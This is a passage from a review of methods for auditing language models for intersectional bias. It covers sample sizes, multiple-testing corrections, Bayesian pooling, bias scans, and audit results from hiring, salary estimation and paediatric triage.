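where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\delta$ is the gap. The $z$ terms come from the normal distribution and equal 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The square bracket measures the randomness of yes-or-no decisions, and near 50% it is about 0.5. The answer is 2.80² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 cases per subgroup. (The general formula is in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases.

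An auditor who tests many subgroups needs more cases in each, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 738 tests, as in Rahul and colleagues' audit of Indian personas, this raises the first $z$ from 1.96 to 3.98 and the requirement to about 4,660 cases per subgroup. Their additive screen uses simulation to limit the same family-wise error rate. An audit of 2,592 subgroups would need about four million cases in total even at the uncorrected figure of 1,570 per subgroup.

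The formula also gives the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can detect with 80% power:

| Cases in each subgroup | One test | 738 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 34 points |
| 308 | 11 points | 19 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 4,660 | 3 points | 5 points |

If a subgroup is too small, even the largest possible disparity is not statistically significant. Suppose a model rejects half of all applicants and all four members of some subgroup. Four rejections in a row would happen by chance one time in 16, or 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Five rejections out of five would fall below it. If the model rejects 80% of all applicants, the subgroup needs at least 14 members, or 44 with a correction for 738 tests. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this limit for different subgroup sizes and overall rejection rates.

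*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a 15-point disparity, which reached statistical significance in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. A finding of "no significant disparity" therefore means very little unless the audit also reports the subgroup's size.

### Unlimited prompts, limited evidence

Writing more prompts seems like an easy way for an auditor of a language model to get enough data on a small group. The auditor can generate another thousand job applications from Dalit women in an afternoon, which an employer can't do.

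A paired audit also needs fewer cases, because each résumé serves as its own comparison. Suppose changing the name changes the decision for 10% of résumés and produces a net gap of 5 percentage points. Only those 10% add randomness to the comparison, so the term in square brackets falls from 0.5 to just under 0.1. The auditor then needs about 306 résumés, each in two versions, or about 908 with the correction for 738 tests.

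The résumés have to be different. Asking a model about the same résumé ten times gives a better estimate of how it treats that résumé, but no information about how it treats any other. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions. The smallest detectable difference between them is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 6.6, because the 198 questions are still a sample.

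Names cause the same problem. Suppose a model has no racial bias, but its scores for individual names vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An audit with five names per group will then often find a gap of 2 points or more between two groups, and occasionally one of 4 points. Even a million prompts with the same ten names would not remove the gap. With 50 names per group, it would seldom exceed 1.2 points. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that take actions as well as answer questions, used five names per group and acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group.

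The survey statistician Leslie Kish had a formula for the loss, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If each template produces $m$ cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor of

$$1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

If 2,000 cases are made from 20 templates, with a modest correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 10.9 and the cases are worth about 183 independent ones. In a paired audit, $\rho$ is the correlation between the gaps, not between the scores. The loss can be this large in practice. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times the naive one, so each question was worth about a ninth of an independent one.

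Statistical software can adjust for clusters of related cases, but the usual adjustment is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the minimum at about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8–12%.

The number of prompts in an audit is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, but the requests used only 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender, and 12 profiles in each of three fields. To account for this reuse, their regression gave each name and profile its own effect, and they repeated the analysis leaving out one name or one profile at a time. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points on how models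 treat politicians, companies and countries. They ran their significance tests on one average per politician, company or country, so the right sample size to report for politicians is 984, which is still large.

Another limit of generated cases is that many have no correct answer. An auditor can write some cases with known answers, such as a sentence whose meaning is obvious or a résumé that lacks a required licence, but can't check whether an invented patient later had a stroke. Any measure that depends on true outcomes, such as equalised odds, needs real people with known histories, who are scarce. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, had 78 subgroups to test, with a median size of 308 patients. The smallest subgroup, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

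### Who bears the burden of doubt

If a subgroup is too small for a clear answer, the auditor still has to report something. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that deal with the doubt in opposite ways. Both set a minimum standard $c$, for example that the model should be right about at least 70% of the people in every subgroup. Let $m$ be its accuracy among the $n$ people in a subgroup. The auditor calculates the range

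$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The *optimist's test* presumes that the model is adequate, and the model fails only if the whole range lies below $c$. The *pessimist's test* presumes that it is inadequate, and the model passes only if the whole range lies above $c$. Here are both tests for a small and a large subgroup, with a standard of 70%:

| People in subgroup | Accuracy | Range | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
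|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65% | 53–77% | Pass | Fail |
| 4,000 | 65% | 64–66% | Fail | Fail |
| 40 | 75% | 64–86% | Pass | Fail |
| 4,000 | 75% | 74–76% | Pass | Pass |

The large subgroup has enough data for both tests to give the same result, but the small subgroup's result depends on which test the auditor picked. If the model is right about anywhere from 23 to 32 of the 40 people in the small subgroup, it passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's.

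Under the optimist's test, a model that serves a small subgroup badly stays in use until someone can prove that it does, so the people in that subgroup bear the risk when evidence is uncertain. The pessimist's test shifts that risk to the developer and to anyone who would have benefited from a model that was in fact good enough. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest the pessimist's test where errors would do more harm.

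The tests also create different incentives. A developer facing the pessimist's test has a reason to collect more data on small subgroups, while one facing the optimist's test may prefer not to. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this worry on 18 datasets and found that the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data. But they also trained the model on the added data, which probably improved it. Collecting more audit data doesn't improve a finished language model, so a company facing the optimist's test still has an incentive to avoid it.

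When an audit checks many subgroups, the optimist's test needs a correction like Bonferroni's. If a model's accuracy were exactly 70% in all 2,592 subgroups, the uncorrected test would wrongly fail it in about 130 of them. The pessimist's test doesn't need a correction, because the model has to pass in every subgroup, but a good model will rarely pass in all of them. With 100 separate subgroups and a 95% chance of passing in each, a model has less than a 1% chance of passing in every one.

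The formula for the range is also unreliable for the smallest subgroups. If a subgroup has one member and the model is right about that person, the range runs from 100% to 100%, and the model passes even the pessimistic test. In one of the 18 datasets, the lower limit on accuracy for a subgroup of one was −11%, which is impossible. An exact binomial calculation avoids both problems and gives a lower limit of 5% for one correct answer out of one.

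Treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved seems better than either presumption. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends this approach, along with publishing the subgroup's raw disparity, its size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. For subgroups too small for statistics ever to settle the question, the paper suggests other evidence, such as which features the model uses and the organisation's past behaviour. The Black women at General Motors had such evidence in the plant's hiring record and seniority rule.

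### Borrowing evidence from similar subgroups

An auditor with ten Black women in the data may have hundreds of Black men and White women. Foulds and colleagues use the larger groups to steady the estimate for the smaller one. They work on the log-odds scale, where a rate $p$ becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and their preferred model has two layers:

$$\gamma_s \sim \text{Normal}(\text{additive prediction for } s,\ \sigma), \qquad p_s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_s}}$$

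The first layer is an additive regression, like the one in the additive screen, that predicts a rate for each subgroup $s$. The second lets the subgroup's true rate differ from that prediction, typically by about $\sigma$. The method estimates both layers and $\sigma$ together from the data. It produces many plausible sets of rates, from which the auditor can calculate any fairness measure and its uncertainty.

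Suppose the additive prediction for a subgroup is 50%, $\sigma$ is 0.3 (about 7 percentage points), and the model shortlists 20% of the subgroup. If that is 200 people out of 1,000, the pooled estimate is about 21%, because the subgroup has enough data to outweigh the additive prediction. If it is two people out of ten, the pooled estimate is about 45%.

Foulds and colleagues tested the approach by estimating differential fairness from 1% of a dataset and comparing the result with estimates from the full dataset. Differential fairness is the largest ratio between subgroups, on a log scale. They used two datasets, the census records and data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The table gives the average error.

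| Method | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Raw counts plus a small constant | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian regression, additive only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian regression with both layers | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Raw counts are useless here because their error is 2.11, while the four-fifths rule corresponds to a value of 0.22. Pooling reduces the error a great deal, but even the lowest errors in the table are about 0.22 or higher. The "true" values were also only the median of the competing methods' estimates from the full data. In a separate test on artificial data with a known answer, the two-layer model and an average of several models were the most accurate overall.

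The main objection to pooling is that it largely assumes interactions are small, which is what an intersectional audit is supposed to test. It pulls a small subgroup's estimate towards the sum of its single-attribute effects, so it will understate a real interaction in the subgroups with the least data. In the example, the 95% range for the ten people is roughly 32–58% if $\sigma$ is fixed at 0.3. If the model shortlists only 20% of such people, that range excludes the true rate. An auditor who reports a pooled estimate should print the raw count beside it.

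### Scanning for the most biased subgroup

Pooling gives an estimate for every subgroup on a list. The *conditional bias scan* of Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, instead searches for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias. The auditor names a protected class, such as Black defendants, and the scan looks within it for people whom the model treats worst in comparison with similar people outside it. It has four steps:

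1. The auditor picks a fairness definition. To look for excess false positives, for example, the scan keeps only defendants who did not reoffend and examines how many of them the tool labelled high-risk.
2. For each Black defendant, the scan estimates the chance of that label for a similar defendant who isn't Black. It does so with a model trained on the other defendants, giving more weight to those who most resemble the Black defendants.
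3. It searches for the subgroup whose actual labels differ most from these estimates. The score is a likelihood ratio, which rises with both the size of the difference and the number of people. The search improves one attribute at a time while holding the others fixed, and restarts from many random points.
4. It repeats the search on shuffled data without bias and compares the best real score with the best shuffled scores. This accounts for the fact that the search picked the most extreme of a huge number of subgroups.

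A mathematical shortcut makes the third step fast. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 possible combinations, but the scan can find the best one by checking only ten.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Boxer and colleagues planted biases in random subgroups of 100 datasets based on the COMPAS records. The scan identified the affected people more accurately than two other methods, including the Auditor of Kearns and colleagues. The other methods did about as well when the bias affected the whole protected class, so the scan's advantage is in finding narrower groups. The comparison somewhat favoured the scan, because the planted subgroups and biases had the form it is designed to detect.

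On the real COMPAS scores, the scan flagged Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the tool labelled 44% of Black men and 19% of others high-risk. For Black defendants of both sexes the figures were 42% and 20%, so narrowing the group to men widened the gap only from 22 to 25 points. A scan by age revealed more. The scores were about equally accurate for older and younger defendants overall, but men aged 25 or over with at most five earlier offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores, so the tool overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's.

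A significant result still needs interpretation. In the simulations, the scans that compare people with the same true outcome also flagged subgroups that had a higher rate of reoffending, even when the predictions were accurate. If the model behind the second step's estimates is wrong, or the data omit something relevant, the scan no longer compares similar people. COMPAS is not a language model, but an auditor could apply the scan to a language model's decisions if each person's attributes and true outcome are known.

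### Choosing which cases to send

All these methods start from data that the auditor already has. An outside auditor may have to pay for every answer from a commercial model, and Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, try to learn as much as possible from each answer. Their *bounded active fairness auditing* starts with a pool of real texts with known correct answers. The goal is to compare the model's AUC in two groups, where AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

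The auditor first sends a small, balanced sample of texts to the model, then trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the model's scores within a set tolerance. One stand-in is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor next sends the texts whose scores differ most between the stand-ins, because those answers will rule out the most possibilities, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

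The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a target, compared with ordinary balanced sampling.

| Task | Target error | Active auditing | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

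The 41-fold saving in the first row is the headline result but the least typical, because the researchers had deliberately given that model a large bias and it was closely related to the stand-ins. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model tested on the biographies, the saving was about fivefold at the stricter target. Only that target is of much use here, because the gap itself was between 0.02 and 0.045. For roughly the first hundred queries, active auditing did worse than balanced sampling.

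The range can also miss the true gap. It contained the gap more than 95% of the time for hate speech but less often for the biographies, where the stand-ins were a poorer match. The method reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs the correct answer and the group for every text in the pool, so it does not solve the shortage of labels for small subgroups. Each experiment used a pool of about 50,000 texts and compared two groups at a time.

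Several auditors may together have enough cases, but they can't always pool them. A hospital, for example, can't simply give its patients' records to another hospital. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the model privately and shares only four numbers: the count of cases and the count of positive decisions in each of two groups. Adding up these counts gives the same gap in positive-decision rates as one audit of all the cases. An auditor working alone can be far off. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose data differed strongly, the middle 90% of their separate estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

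Nobody can check the counts, so dishonest auditors can distort the result. Two among 22 were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. As a defence, Biswas and colleagues have auditors report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and give less weight to those whose new counts don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence worked less well for models close to the limit, and the researchers assumed that dishonest auditors do not coordinate.

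## Where disparities lie in hiring and medical decisions

Two audits from 2024 and 2025 strongly influenced the debate about language models in hiring. Both found that models treated Black men worst, but one found that models favored men overall and the other that they favored women. The models tested in both audits are now old, and later audits have found different patterns.

### Black men in the two early audits

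Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three *embedding models*, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, because an American with that name is about equally likely to be Black or White. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The top 10% of résumés for each job description counted as selected.

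Each comparison of two subgroups had 27 tests, one for every combination of model and occupation:

| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

When the researchers compared all men with all women, male names were favored in 14 tests and female names in three, even though female names were favored in more tests than male names within each race. The cut-off may partly explain this reversal. White résumés that miss the top 10% of an all-White pool can reach it when half the pool has Black names, and men may do better among those résumés. The counts also don't measure the size of the gaps.

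The race result depended on how common the names were. The researchers had first chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black ones in a large collection of text, to imitate the US population. With equally common names, Black names were favored in 14 of the 27 tests for race and White names in six. The first set of names is closer to a real applicant pool, but it can't separate the effect of race from the effect of how common a name is.

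An, Huang, Lin and Tai published the second audit in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They describe it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and names, and five models scored them from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these average scores, relative to White men with the same qualifications:

| | Men | Women |
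|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

The gender gap is 0.68 points among Black applicants and 0.22 among White applicants, so the interaction is 0.46 points. Being Black lowers a man's score and raises a woman's, which makes the interaction a crossover. With equal numbers in each subgroup, an audit of race alone would have found a race gap of 0.07 points, about a quarter of the gap between Black and White men.

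A difference of half a point out of 100 affects the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than White men to pass, White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores. The pattern hardly changed between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

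### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested a wider range of models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

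The table shows the gaps in percentage points, from the oldest model to the newest. A plus sign means White or male names did better, and an asterisk marks results still significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
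| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by more than the 1.6-point gap that Gao, Jiang and Yan cite from a field experiment with 108 large US employers. No later model significantly favoured White or male names. Seven favoured Black names and nine favoured women. These gaps are mostly small, but Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when prompts included realistic details about the employer. They reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal activations.

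Gao, Jiang and Yan interpret the change as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by the training developers use to make models behave well. The later results are consistent enough to show that the old bias is no longer typical. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so the audit's evidence for the old bias comes from a single model. The audit also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, when the prompt and the advertisements were the same.

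### What the pooled gaps could hide

For the gender test, the researchers wrote four versions of each applicant: a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. They compared men with women within each race, then averaged the two gaps. The published tables contain only this average, although the same data could also give the gender gap within each race and the interaction between gender and race.

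Opposite gender gaps in the two races could cancel out in that average. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the man in 1,738 pairs and the woman in 1,684, for a pooled gap of 0.11 points. In the most extreme case, all the pairs favouring men would come from one race and all those favouring women from the other. Men would then lead by 7.2 points in one race and trail by 7.0 in the other. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled figure doesn't rule it out. With this many pairs, the researchers could probably detect an interaction between gender and race of about 0.7 points in that model, if the pairs were independent.

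The omission matters most for Black men. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo penalized Black men even though it clearly favored women overall and showed almost no overall race gap. In the pooled tables, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b also clearly favor women and show almost no race gap. Any of them could still treat Black men worse than White men if it treats Black women better than White women. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the disadvantage for Black men that both early audits found has disappeared.

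It also reports no breakdown by occupation or qualification, and yes-or-no answers leave no cut-off to vary.

### Higher salary estimates for men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). They gave every version to each model twice, telling it to act first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert trained in fairness.

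The male versions had the higher average salary in all 60 combinations of racial group, model and role. Averaged over the six groups, the gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. An audit of GPT-3.5's salary estimates would therefore find that they favour men, whereas An and colleagues found that its scores favour women.

Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. To separate the effect of wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, the researchers swapped the two independently in 300 résumés and gave them to four models. With the wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.2–1.5% in three models playing an ordinary recruiter, but only Llama showed a clear effect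 when playing a senior expert. The male wording raised the estimate in all four models and both roles. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

The direction of the gender gap did not depend on race. Race made a less consistent difference. In the ordinary recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. These comparisons are also harder to interpret because, in a check, four models classified the White versions as White only 8% of the time. The headline figures average over résumés from 24 occupational categories, so they don't show which jobs have the gap. Salary estimates also have no cut-off, although an employer's pay bands might create one.

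### Qualifications, cut-offs and names

A model may respond to names differently when a candidate is weak. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whichever gender or racial group the name suggested. One Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job higher when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. The effect of having a name is a disparity only when it differs between groups, as when a DeepSeek model rated the human resources résumé higher only for female names.

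Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, varied qualifications more systematically. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Four open models judged each version in several ways, including a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision. The table shows the number of jobs for which the result fell when three required qualifications were missing, and the cut-off score that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions.

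| Model | Score fell | Shortlisted less often | Matching cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 | 73 |

MiniMax-M3 cut a software engineer's score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the engineer every time. An audit that checks only such a model's yes-or-no decisions would miss most effects of names on its scores, since even missing qualifications seldom change those decisions.

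The researchers then added names, comparing surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. Neither scores nor shortlisting differed significantly overall, but some individual scores differed a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the full engineering résumé, but 55 and 78 respectively when two qualifications were missing. In another case, the résumé with the protected group's surname scored 23 points higher. These examples are a reason to test whether names matter more on weak résumés, but they aren't evidence of it because the researchers picked them after seeing the results.

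A parallel test used 400 first names from ten combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. It produced 29 significant differences between these subgroups, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave the same orthopaedic surgeon a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. Both scores are far above 56, so the gap would probably not affect a yes-or-no shortlist, but it would matter to an employer who interviews only the top scorers.

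Comparing subgroups in pairs doesn't show whether race and gender interact. In September 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested directly for an interaction. Six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements contained subtly exclusionary language, the ratings were lowest for Black women (6.80) and Black men (6.78). Ratings differed by gender by at most 0.16 points within any racial group, and the test found no interaction. This is weak evidence about hiring decisions because the models rated interest in a job, not who should get it.

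### Human employers and the type of job

People also discriminate. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026), a field audit, locates their discrimination more precisely than most audits of models do. In 2016 and 2017, the researchers sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements. About 15% got a callback. The callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men than for White men, and 1.4 points lower for Black women.

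The gaps were widest in management, where Black men were 5.1 points behind White men, compared with 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. Black women, White women and Hispanic men were also significantly behind in management, by at least 3.3 points each. Hispanic women had no significant gap.

These figures imply that race and gender interact. If their effects added up, Black women in management would trail White men by at least 8.4 points (5.1 for race and 3.3 for gender), but the actual gap was no more than 5.1. The pattern looks more like a preference for White men over almost everyone else than like two separate penalties. An and colleagues found a quite different pattern, in which their models gave low scores to Black men in particular.

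Qualifications narrowed the gaps only in some jobs. The researchers randomly gave some applicants a sales internship, or skills in both programming and data analysis. In jobs where employers could rely more on objective criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points respectively, enough to close it. They did not narrow it in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement. Braun and colleagues argue that judging a candidate's "fit" leaves more room for prejudice. The types of job were not randomly assigned, so something else about those jobs may explain the difference.

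Each racial and gender group had only two names, so the gaps may partly reflect those particular names. This matters less when comparing types of job, because each type was tested with the same names.

Language models have not shown the same concentration in management. An and colleagues found similar biases across types of job, and the models that Wilson and Caliskan tested preferred Black names in only two occupations, one of which was a category of managers. In the pymetrics games that Bommasani and colleagues studied, results did vary by position, and not only for Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that the tool also breached the four-fifths rule against Asian applicants in some positions, and that 15% of Asian applicants had applied to one of those positions.

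### The Workday lawsuit

The most prominent legal test of automated hiring is a case against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

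Those claims concern race, gender and age. A finding on any one of them would not show how the software treated older Black women, for example. The audits of general-purpose models cannot settle the case either, because the outcome depends on how Workday's own tools treated applicants.

### Which details change a medical decision

Emergency departments use *triage* to decide who needs treatment first. US hospitals commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether social details change a model's rating of a sick child. A model rated each of 352 real cases alone, then again with one extra line, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured". They instructed the model to ignore such details unless they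 directly changed the clinical urgency.

The researchers tested ten models and dropped one whose answers changed too much from run to run. The table shows the results for the other nine when the extra line gave the child's race, ethnicity or language.

| Model | Rating unchanged | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89% | 1% | 10% |
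| MedGemma-4B-IT | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28% | 27% | 44% |

Neither size nor medical training made models reliably more stable. MedGemma-27B-IT mostly shifted children's ratings toward less urgent, which could delay their care, while several other models mostly shifted them toward more urgent.

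However, ratings can be unstable without a disparity between groups. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, adding the line "White" changed 16% of ratings and adding the line for non-Hispanic Black children changed 19%. Both lines lowered the urgency slightly more often than they raised it, so most of the effect came from adding a line about race, and little came from which race it gave. Finding a disparity requires comparing two values of the same detail, as the table does for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

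| Added detail | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Needs an interpreter | 9% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Low-income area | 3% | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Stable housing | 18% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 3% | 16% | 1% | 3% |
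| Arrived on a weekday | 16% | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Arrived on a busy night or weekend | 7% | 8% | 11% | 3% |

The original model tended to rate disadvantaged children as more urgent and well-off children as less urgent. A child with stable housing could therefore wait longer than a disadvantaged child with the same symptoms, even though the pattern may look like caution. The effects of some other details are harder to classify as bias. A concern about safety at home raised the urgency rating for 33% of children, and a nurse might reasonably react the same way.

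The fine-tuned model was trained on about 117,000 cases that nurses had rated for urgency. Across all the added details, it changed 5.3% of its ratings, compared with 16.0% for the original. It still responded to medically relevant details. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, while the original did so in 86%. Its largest remaining shift came from arrival on a busy night or weekend, which lowered the urgency rating for 11% of children.

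Fine-tuning on the task therefore seems to help, at least for this model. A second test on 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook gave similar results, but it may not be independent because the training data also included 245 such cases. A model that agrees with nurses can also reproduce their biases. The audit changed one detail at a time, so it can't show how a model handles combinations, for example a Hispanic child who also needs an interpreter and has no insurance.

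### Where the audits agree

The gender findings are more consistent when sorted by the type of decision the model makes. Recent models tend to favour women or treat the genders about equally when choosing whom to interview, but Keita and colleagues' models favoured men when estimating a salary. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labour market in which men earn more, whereas a callback is only a choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results don't fully fit this pattern. It favoured women in An and colleagues' scores and men in Gao, Jiang and Yan's callbacks, perhaps because the prompts differed or because OpenAI released several versions under that name.

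GPT-3.5-turbo called back more White applicants, but about half of the later models called back more Black applicants. The findings are more consistent for Black men than for Black applicants as a whole, since both early audits found that Black men ranked last, but nobody has reported whether that is still true of the 2026 models. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests themselves. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, for instance, the order of the options affected decisions about as much as the demographic cue did.

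The best-supported finding about where disparities lie is that they depend on the model. In Roy and colleagues' test, all the significant differences for US names came from one model out of four. In the triage test, the share of ratings that changed with race or language ranged from 5% to 72%. An employer or hospital can't infer from an audit of one model how another will behave, even when both come from the same developer.

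## Where disparities lie in answers, explanations and tone

Most people who use a language model get answers, explanations or advice from it, not decisions. To check for disparities in that text, some audits ask questions with one correct answer and count the mistakes that match a stereotype. Others compare the difficulty, length or tone of what a model writes for different people.

### Questions about two people

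The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of short stories about two people. Each story comes with a question, and the possible answers are the first person, the second person, or that nobody can tell. In one item, a Black man walks up to the narrator, who is sitting under a tree, and a White woman walks up five minutes later. The question is which of them was trying to buy drugs.

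In the *ambiguous* version, the story ends there, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The *disambiguated* version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy cannabis, so the correct answer is the woman. Naming the man in either version is a stereotyped mistake. Half of the questions are negative, like this one, and half are not, such as which person had no part in a theft.

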